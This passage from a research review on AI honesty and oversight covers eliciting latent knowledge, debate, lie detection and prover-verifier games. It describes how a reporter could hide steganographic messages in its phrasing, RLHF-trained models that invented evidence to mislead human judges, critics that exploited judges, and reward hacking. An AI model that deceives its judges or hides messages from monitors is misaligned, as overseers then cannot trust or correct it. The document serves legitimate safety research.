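Other results are weaker. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches that simulated audiences would prefer. Misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40% with one model and audience, but by only 6% to 14% in four other comparisons, which is less than the untrained models varied between runs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training against a single reward model did not systematically lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. This is somewhat reassuring about questions with known answers, but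 it doesn't show what the same training does to answers nobody can check.

### Choosing the words

A large answer space also contains many honest answers to the same question. Suppose Alice wired the $1,000 to repay a loan. The assistant could say "She's paying you back", "That's the money she borrowed in March" or "Loan repayment". If wording the answer involves ten two-way choices, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 honest versions, and the person who writes the training answer picks one.

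Under Christiano's naive training strategy, the AI learns to reproduce that person's answer. Its score usually depends on how much probability it gave to the exact words. If it knows why Alice sent the money but treats all 1,024 versions as equally likely, its penalty is 10 bits. If it predicts each choice with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its average penalty is about 4.7 bits. Training therefore rewards it for modelling the person, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

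The AI has to choose which truth to tell as well as how to word it. Alice sent the money because she owed it, had promised to pay by Friday, and had just received her salary. The best reason to give depends on what the owner wants to know, so an honest policy also needs some understanding of people to answer well.

Understanding people is not dishonest in itself, but a policy optimised for credibility needs that understanding too. Christiano earlier worried about an AI whose job already requires it to predict people. The wording argument extends this worry to an AI whose job has nothing to do with people, because learning to phrase its answers is enough to teach it to predict them. When a question is yes-or-no and the judges are right about it, the AI only has to predict the correct answer.

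As a remedy, Christiano suggested penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse, instead of training the AI to match people's answers. A judge compares two of the AI's answers, and training makes one less likely only if the judge is sure it is worse. The AI is then not penalised for wording an honest answer unusually, and it gains nothing by guessing how a particular person would have put it.

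The judge can still confidently reject a true answer that sounds far-fetched, such as the news of the merger talks. The remedy also does nothing about a plausible invented answer, because the judge has no clear reason to think it worse than the truth. So the remedy removes one incentive to model the judge, but something else has to lead the model to be honest, such as honesty being simpler to learn. Christiano thought the idea still had many problems and that it wasn't obvious whether they could be solved.

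It also comes late for current language models, because they learn to predict a huge amount of human writing before anyone trains them to answer questions. By then, they already have a detailed model of how people write and what they are likely to say. Christiano recognised that developers might have to keep this kind of training to make competitive systems.

### Hidden messages and small answer spaces

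The largest group of prize-winning proposals in ARC's competition would train the reporter to be useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help more than a human simulator's answers, which are based only on the plan and the footage.

The Alignment Research Center found a simple way for the reporter to cheat using steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The reporter keeps giving the answers a person would believe and hides the useful information in their phrasing. For example, "The diamond is safe" could mean one thing to the second AI and "The diamond remains safe" another. With 1,024 possible wordings, each answer can carry ten bits of hidden information.

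When people cannot settle the questions, the reporter can also hide information in its answers by following a private code instead of the truth. ARC pointed out that a code can carry more information than true answers unless the true answers are as unpredictable as possible. If the truth is "yes" nine times out of ten, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, while a coded answer can carry a full bit.

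This is why entrants proposed small answer spaces. A reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" cannot vary its phrasing. Others proposed changing the phrasing while keeping the meaning. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* describes a model for this, the "Synonymizer", which rewrites each message in a different form. Researchers who measure consistency similarly group answers by meaning before comparing them. Entrants combined these ideas with consistency constraints, so that a reporter could not make up each uncertain answer separately. Together, these measures might make it computationally much harder to encode a message.

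ARC's harder counterexample gets around both measures. The reporter chooses a complete possible world that fits everything people know, and its choice of world is the message. ARC's simplest illustration uses events on the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on any other answer. The answers to forty yes-or-no questions about such events can carry 40 bits, enough for about a trillion different messages, without contradicting each other. A long series of answers can therefore carry a lot of information even when each question has only a few possible answers.

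Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but once tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts open too, including whether any tampering took place. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could encode messages this way efficiently, and called assuming so "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption". It therefore gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that only this counterexample defeated, and honourable mentions worth $1,000 to those that the phrasing trick defeated.

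In reply, the Synonymizer proposal suggests that developers could train several AIs and have them read one another's notes during training. Different AIs would probably develop different private codes, so only the ordinary meaning would get through. The proposal concedes that the codes would eventually converge. Even if they never did, swapping notes would remove only hidden messages. It would not remove plausible false stories, because other AIs can understand those from their ordinary meaning.

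Small answer spaces do not guarantee honesty in theory either. In Friedl and colleagues' formal model, an answer is just the value of a variable, so it has no phrasing. Their impossibility theorem still holds, because the answer space contains a judge's mistaken value as well as the true one.

### Short answers compared with free text

Few experiments compare short answers with free text, and those that do mostly measure knowledge rather than honesty. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots one day's news questions with and without five answer options. Average accuracy was about 87% with the options and 70–71% without them, and even the best systems lost 11 to 13 points. A chatbot that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score only 76% with the options, so most of the difference must have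 another cause, such as clues in the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often choose the right answer on popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, and that the rankings of several models changed significantly with free-form answers.

Multiple choice therefore leaves a bluffer less room to invent, but it can also help the bluffer find the right answer. Free text removes that help and makes the test harder to score. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks inside a model for knowledge it is withholding. On a multiple-choice question, the method can check which of the options the model recognises. Free text has no options, so the researchers used the model's attempts at trivia questions as candidate answers. With an honest model, the method picked the correct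 candidate 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance and 56% for a method based on how often the model's answers agreed. After the researchers trained the model to conceal its knowledge, the method still scored 74%. But a method that used only the text scored 68%, because the correct answer to a factual question also tends to be the most relevant candidate.

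## Experiments on how well people and model judges spot false answers

A judge who has no answer key and cannot look inside the model must rely on the answer alone. For decades, psychologists have studied people in a similar position by asking them whether strangers are lying. More recently, researchers have run comparable tests using language models' answers.

### People judging people

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether statements by 4,435 others were lies or truths. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The typical study had about 41 participants judging 16 statements, each lasting just under a minute, and most studies used equal numbers of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which participants had special training, used a polygraph or already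 knew the speaker. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that professionals such as police officers, courtroom judges and psychiatrists are only slightly more accurate than novices, averaging 54.5% compared with 53.3%.

The judges classified 61% of the truths correctly but only 47% of the lies. This is mostly because they called about 57% of all statements true, and a bias towards "true" raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies. They believed 61.3% of truths and 52.5% of lies, so a truth was about 1.17 times as likely to be believed as a lie (the likelihood ratio). If a speaker is equally likely to be lying or honest, learning that a judge believed them raises the probability that they are honest from 50% to about 54%.

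The even mix of lies and truths also affects accuracy, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the same data to account for it. At the same rates, a judge who heard nine truths for every lie would be right 60% of the time, and one who heard nine lies for every truth would be right only 49% of the time. Trust works best when most speakers are honest, but someone investigating a model doesn't know whether that is true.

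Bond and DePaulo attribute the results to a double standard. People see their own lies as minor and excusable, but they picture other liars as anxious and ashamed. They are therefore slow to call anyone a liar, and when they do, they are often reacting to the speaker's nervousness. In silent video, judges thought 54% of speakers were truthful when the speakers had no special motive to be believed, but only 47% when they did.

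Few of the usual cues to lying carry over to text. *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability* describes an earlier review of 158 possible cues. Some, such as vocal pitch and response duration, did predict lying, but too weakly to be of much use. A model's written answer has no pitch, and its length depends on how the developers trained it, which leaves only the content to judge. People judge written transcripts about as well as recordings with sound, and better than silent video, so a reader loses little by not seeing or hearing the speaker.

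If lying affects people's wording, it is because they know the truth and have to depart from it. A model that has learned to produce whatever sounds right may show no such effect. The 54% figure is therefore better evidence of how readily people believe things than of how well they would spot a model's false answers.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first direct test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward that stands in for people's ratings. The researchers compared small open models before and after this training. They measured truthfulness, meaning whether the answers were correct, and did not try to find out what the models believed.

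In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time for most people to read it all. The 35 judges were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and many were teachers, writers or editors. The researchers had dropped ten others, mainly for low accuracy or for simply agreeing with the model.

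In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted any rating above 50% as approval.

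For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its official tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Passing those two tests correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

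| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the judges would have done better by tossing a coin.

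The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, false approvals could rise just because training removed the obvious mistakes and left ones that were harder to spot on average, even if the model had not become any more convincing.

The judges put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). A few gullible judges can't explain the result either, because between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

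The judges' written comments and the answers themselves suggest why approval rose. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. Asked about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and a judge commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed that its argument was unreliable. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent, so checking for contradictions became less useful.

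Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests a judge wrote, typically three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried and the original model's program did not, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original's passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so their faults were harder to find by reading.

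When the researchers instead rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less. Judges were often unsure about the reading answers, because this reward did nothing to improve the explanations. On programming, judges became more confident and their confidence was better calibrated. But this reward requires an answer key, so developers can't use it for questions whose answers can't be checked.

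### A reward that never saw the passage

It is disputed whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

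The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They then withheld the passages but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, although they say in their summary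 that it does.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the model's input cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

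The critics have the better argument about standard practice, since the original paper never mentioned that the reward model lacked the passage. But when answers can't be checked, developers have to train models with a reward that is computed without access to the truth. Under that condition, the model learned to argue more convincingly without becoming more accurate. It usually had no way of knowing the right answer in training, so this is evidence about bluffing rather than about a model hiding what it believes, as the trading assistant did.

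Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language in AI assistants before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. All four kinds became more common in the study's Marketplace test. Paltering is especially hard for a judge to detect because checking each statement separately won't reveal it.

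*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for larger models. It found deception in around 80% of responses from the smallest models it tested and in less than 20% from the largest. The model that graded the responses could compare each one with the information supplied for the task. A judge of an answer that cannot be checked lacks such information, and would find it harder to tell whether a larger model was deceiving less often or just more skilfully.

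### Warmth, persuasion and accuracy

A model can become less accurate even if nobody rewards it for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

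According to the paper's summary, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the original models. On plain questions, the average increase was 7.4 points, and the largest was 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. A user's sadness doesn't change the correct answer to a medical question, so the wider gap suggests that the warm models were responding partly to what the user might want to hear.

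Two controls indicate that warmth probably caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the warm models still believed the correct answers they no longer gave.

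The political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasiveness and accuracy separately, using 19 models, 707 issues and 466,769 fact-checked claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A prompt to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, changing opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point on average.

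Training after the initial learning from text affected how persuasive a model was more than its size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, moved opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points, while ten times as much computing in the initial training predicted a gain of only 1.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion that GPT-4o produced remained a month later.

These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model told to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones. Either way, a judge who takes detail as a sign of knowledge will tend to favour a model that makes many claims, reliable or not.

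### Whether model judges do better

Model judges can read a 5,000-token passage in seconds and don't get tired, but they have a mixed record at detecting human lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's accuracy was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and people's opinions of their friends, but nearly 80% on statements from real trials. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent instead of a student made no meaningful difference.

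How a disagreement is presented affects whether a model accepts another model's answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a different answer from another model. The model's own first answer was right in about half of the cases. When a user raised the other answer as an objection, with full reasoning, the models switched to it 56% of the time. When they saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one, they switched 44% of the time. GPT-4o mini was the only model that switched more often in the side-by-side comparison.

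A bare assertion was the most effective challenge. When the user just wrote "The answer should be C", the models backed down 84.5% of the time. They did so in 93% of cases where their first answer was wrong and 76% of cases where it was right, so backing down was only about 1.2 times as likely after a wrong answer. In the side-by-side comparison, the rates averaged 56% and 31%, a ratio of about 1.8. The comparison was therefore better at distinguishing wrong first answers from right ones, although the models still abandoned many correct answers. Pressing a model until it backs down is therefore a poor test of whether it was honest the first time.

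False evidence can also mislead model judges. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's score on the hardest claims fell from 0.95 to 0.39 in the first round of deceptive evidence and to 0.25 by the fifth. The score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations older, fell from 0.85 to 0.18, so GPT-5 was only slightly more resistant. Both models are now out of date, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

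The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a judge labelled 57.5% of one trained model's responses deceptive under one set of instructions and 74% under a stricter set. A human annotator reviewed the 33 responses on which the verdicts differed and labelled 28 deceptive. Under the looser instructions, the judge had missed many half-truths and evasions.

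When a question has no answer key, researchers can only measure how well a model judge agrees with people. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* did this for difficult conceptual questions, including philosophical ones. The judge rated whether an answer concealed confusion, put avoiding offence ahead of the evidence, or just repeated common wisdom. Of about a dozen judge designs, the best one had models debate the answer. After calibration on three examples, its ratings had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, which is roughly how well two panels of reviewers agreed about papers at a major machine-learning conference.

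The agreement is fairly good, but picking the best of a dozen designs probably inflates the figure. Where people are easily fooled, a judge that agrees with them will be fooled too. The study also warns that the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to score well with the judge.

Using a different model as the final judge may give little protection against a model trained to persuade. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models to persuade another model, and the skill carried over to models not used in the training. They also cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched people's poorly, so an argument's failure to persuade a model judge is weak evidence that it would fail to persuade people.

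People who use a good automatic judge do not necessarily judge well themselves. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people the verdicts of a lie detector with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth 90% of the time. People who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. That was much better than the 0.57 reached by people with a nearly useless detector, but worse than if they had followed the good detector every time. As the title indicates, they wrongly dismissed some of its confident accusations, which fits the reluctance to call people liars that Bond and DePaulo described.

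### What the judges' approval hides

The researchers could measure these error rates only because they knew the correct answers. Developers without an answer key would have seen only the approval rate. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, that rate rose by 6 to 9 points, which looks like progress. Checking a few of the model's answers by hand might not have corrected that impression, because the developers would have been as easy to mislead as the judges.

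These experiments need an answer key, which also limits the questions researchers can study. Readers with plenty of time had settled the reading questions, and a full set of tests could settle whether a program worked, so judges with more time would probably have caught many of the errors. More time may not help judges work out what Bob is thinking or why a model gave a particular answer, and without a key, researchers can't measure how often judges get such questions wrong.

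## Debate, cross-examination and separate questioning

A judge who can ask questions has an advantage over one who only reads answers, because someone who makes up an answer doesn't know which details the judge will ask about. Police use this advantage when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose both suspects say they had dinner together. An officer asks each of them the same five questions, such as who paid and who sat nearer the door, and each question has four plausible answers. If the suspects invented the dinner without agreeing on these details, all five answers will match about once in 1,000 attempts (1/4⁵ = 1/1,024). If they really had dinner and their memories match on each detail 90% of the time, all five answers will match 59% of the time. Five matches are therefore about 600 times as likely from an honest pair.

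This advantage disappears if the suspects rehearsed the right details. It also disappears if they had dinner on Thursday and claim it was Friday, because they can describe a real evening and will agree about nearly everything. To catch that lie, the officer needs outside evidence, such as the restaurant's bookings.

### Two provers and a weak checker

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, has an exact version of questioning in separate rooms. A verifier with limited computing time and a supply of random numbers questions provers, which have unlimited computing power and try to make it accept a claim. With one prover, the verifier can check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that with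 two provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can check any claim in NEXP. That class includes problems that experts believe to be far harder, whose written proofs may be exponentially long.

The second prover helps because a lone prover can adapt its later answers to earlier questions. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. Because the second prover sees only that question, its answers amount to a fixed table, with one answer for each question. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table on any of them, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing. If the first prover does this in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance that the verifier never notices is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

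The provers can still agree on a false table beforehand. Babai and colleagues let the verifier catch this by turning the claim into a statement about the sum of a polynomial (an expression such as 3x² + 2x) over a huge number of inputs. In each round, the prover states a simpler polynomial, and the verifier checks that it fits the previous one and substitutes a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if the verifier chooses from 3,000 numbers, a prover that has lied once has at least a 99.9% chance of having to lie again in the next round. Each lie is about a simpler polynomial than the last, until only a number is left, which the verifier can check.

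The proof therefore requires provers who commit to one set of answers, random questions, and a precise definition of truth that the verifier can apply at the end. Developers can partly meet the first two requirements with a single language model by putting each question to a fresh copy that can't see the other answers, and by drawing the questions from a large pool. The copies share any story they learned in training, but the theorem allows provers to agree on a story in advance.

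Open questions lack the proof's definition of truth. In the proof, a false table must break a rule of arithmetic in enough places for a random check to find one. The statement "The shares looked cheap" breaks no such rule even if it is false, and the questioning never leads to a number that the owner can calculate. Honest copies of a model might also disagree because ordinary language is imprecise, for example over whether a letter is "cold" or merely "formal", so a mismatch is weaker evidence of lying than it is in the proof.

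### Debate and the saved copy

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed using a second AI as the questioner. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge does not need to follow every step, because each debater can point to the weakest one in the other's argument.

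*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and another says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the second disputes what one library function does, and their disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

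In theory, a judge with limited computing time can settle any PSPACE problem through debate if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The only experiment in the 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits, and the paper only proposed debate in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics. Dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this with AIs, the researchers proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later put clarifying questions to that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. A dishonest debater must then either settle the details in advance, which gives its opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting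 itself. Questioning the copy is like questioning a second suspect in another room, and in theory it has the same effect, extending the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the judge's task to picking the better of two answers, because it can be unclear whether a sentence such as "The King of France is bald" is true or false. When the answers are probabilities, picking a winner would reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening and the honest debater says so, while the other says 99.99%. The overconfident debater looks more accurate 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, it gains about 0.03 bits over the honest debater when the event happens but loses about 7.6 bits when it doesn't, so the honest debater scores about 0.12 bits higher on average.

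### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when the dishonest debater doesn't know which step of its argument is false. For example, quick tests show that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it has no factors can pick a number X and argue that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but neither can tell which. If the debate moves to one of them, the dishonest debater splits it in the same way.

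Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge can see that finding factors is harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. A debater defending a false answer picks a related statement that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the statement supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has several false statements to build on.

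The judge then sees a long argument that one side says is unlikely to contain a mistake and the other says contains one somewhere. Honest arguments can look the same. Two that the researchers wrote out had about 30 steps each when they were less than half finished. If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 100 random steps will find nothing wrong 90% of the time. An honest argument always passes this check, so it is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as the dishonest one.

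Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is small enough to check or would still hold despite a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Theoretical repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest AI can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. However, the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people could check.

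*Avoiding Obfuscation* removes that requirement with a method called prover-estimator debate. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, assigns each a probability, and Alice earns points only by showing where his probabilities are wrong and in which direction. In the factoring example, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the ranges. Alice doesn't know which range contains a factor, so she can't correct him and earns almost nothing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in how the first version of the proof defined a stable argument. The method's protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions.

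*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method that works for each question. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones and states which are true. Bob either shows that the result is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a smaller claim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

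Their example is a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the real share is below half, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a bad one when he picks a paper at random from her list. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

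The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If ρ is 4 in each of three rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following an error through all of them, so 300 repetitions catch a false claim about 99% of the time. Checking 99 claims at each of three levels would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers.

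The guarantee assumes that both sides agree on how the smaller claims settle the larger one, that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and that Alice knows a robust argument for what she is defending. A conclusion that depends on all 20 of its steps has a ρ of 20, so it may lose under the rules even if it is true. The trading assistant might win with many independent signs of a merger, but could lose with one long chain of inference. In either case, the debate has to end in a claim the owner can judge, such as whether two executives took the same flight. The theorem doesn't apply if the only claim left is about what Bob in the trading example is thinking.

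A debater can also pursue other aims even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shift its probability estimates by less than the verifier's tolerance and still win. These shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information grows with the number of rounds.

### Debates before real judges

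The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models read a passage hidden from the judge and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote the passage, and a program marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the passage nor a debate.

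Debate may have helped mainly because the quotations gave the judges facts they had lacked. In experiments later in 2024, judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer without a debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which one model defends its answer without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer are in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

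Debate raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. The critics in those pairs were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked the objections instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can trace what happens. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Also, when an answer cannot be checked, a critic cannot offer evidence like a failing input.

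Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither had a hidden passage to quote.

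Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the consultancy group started ten points higher, and a debate that only made people doubt their first answers would also move accuracy from 41.3% towards 50%. Based on the percentages, the debate group probably had about 90 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% clearly from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate changes wrong beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth.

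Combining the judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

Results for single model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been chance. Stronger judges are now available, but in practice the debaters would be stronger too.

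### Training against a critic

None of those experiments trained the debaters, so they don't show what happens when a model learns to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution first and received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

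Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the first model reply to the criticism made up for this.

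The benefit depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default. A similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 also improved accuracy, but its critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Without an answer key, developers might not notice a critic that wins slightly too often, though they would notice one that always wins.

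### Games between provers and verifiers

In a prover-verifier game, developers train the judge as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a version in which a powerful prover argues for one answer, true or not, and a weaker verifier learns when to accept it. The paper shows that the game has good solutions if the verifier commits to a strategy first or both choose at once, but it can fail if the prover commits first. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" 60% of the time and the prover wins whenever the verifier says "yes". A prover that commits first can send nothing informative, and the verifier's best reply is then to say "yes" every time, so the prover always wins. Sending real proofs would win only 60% of the time.

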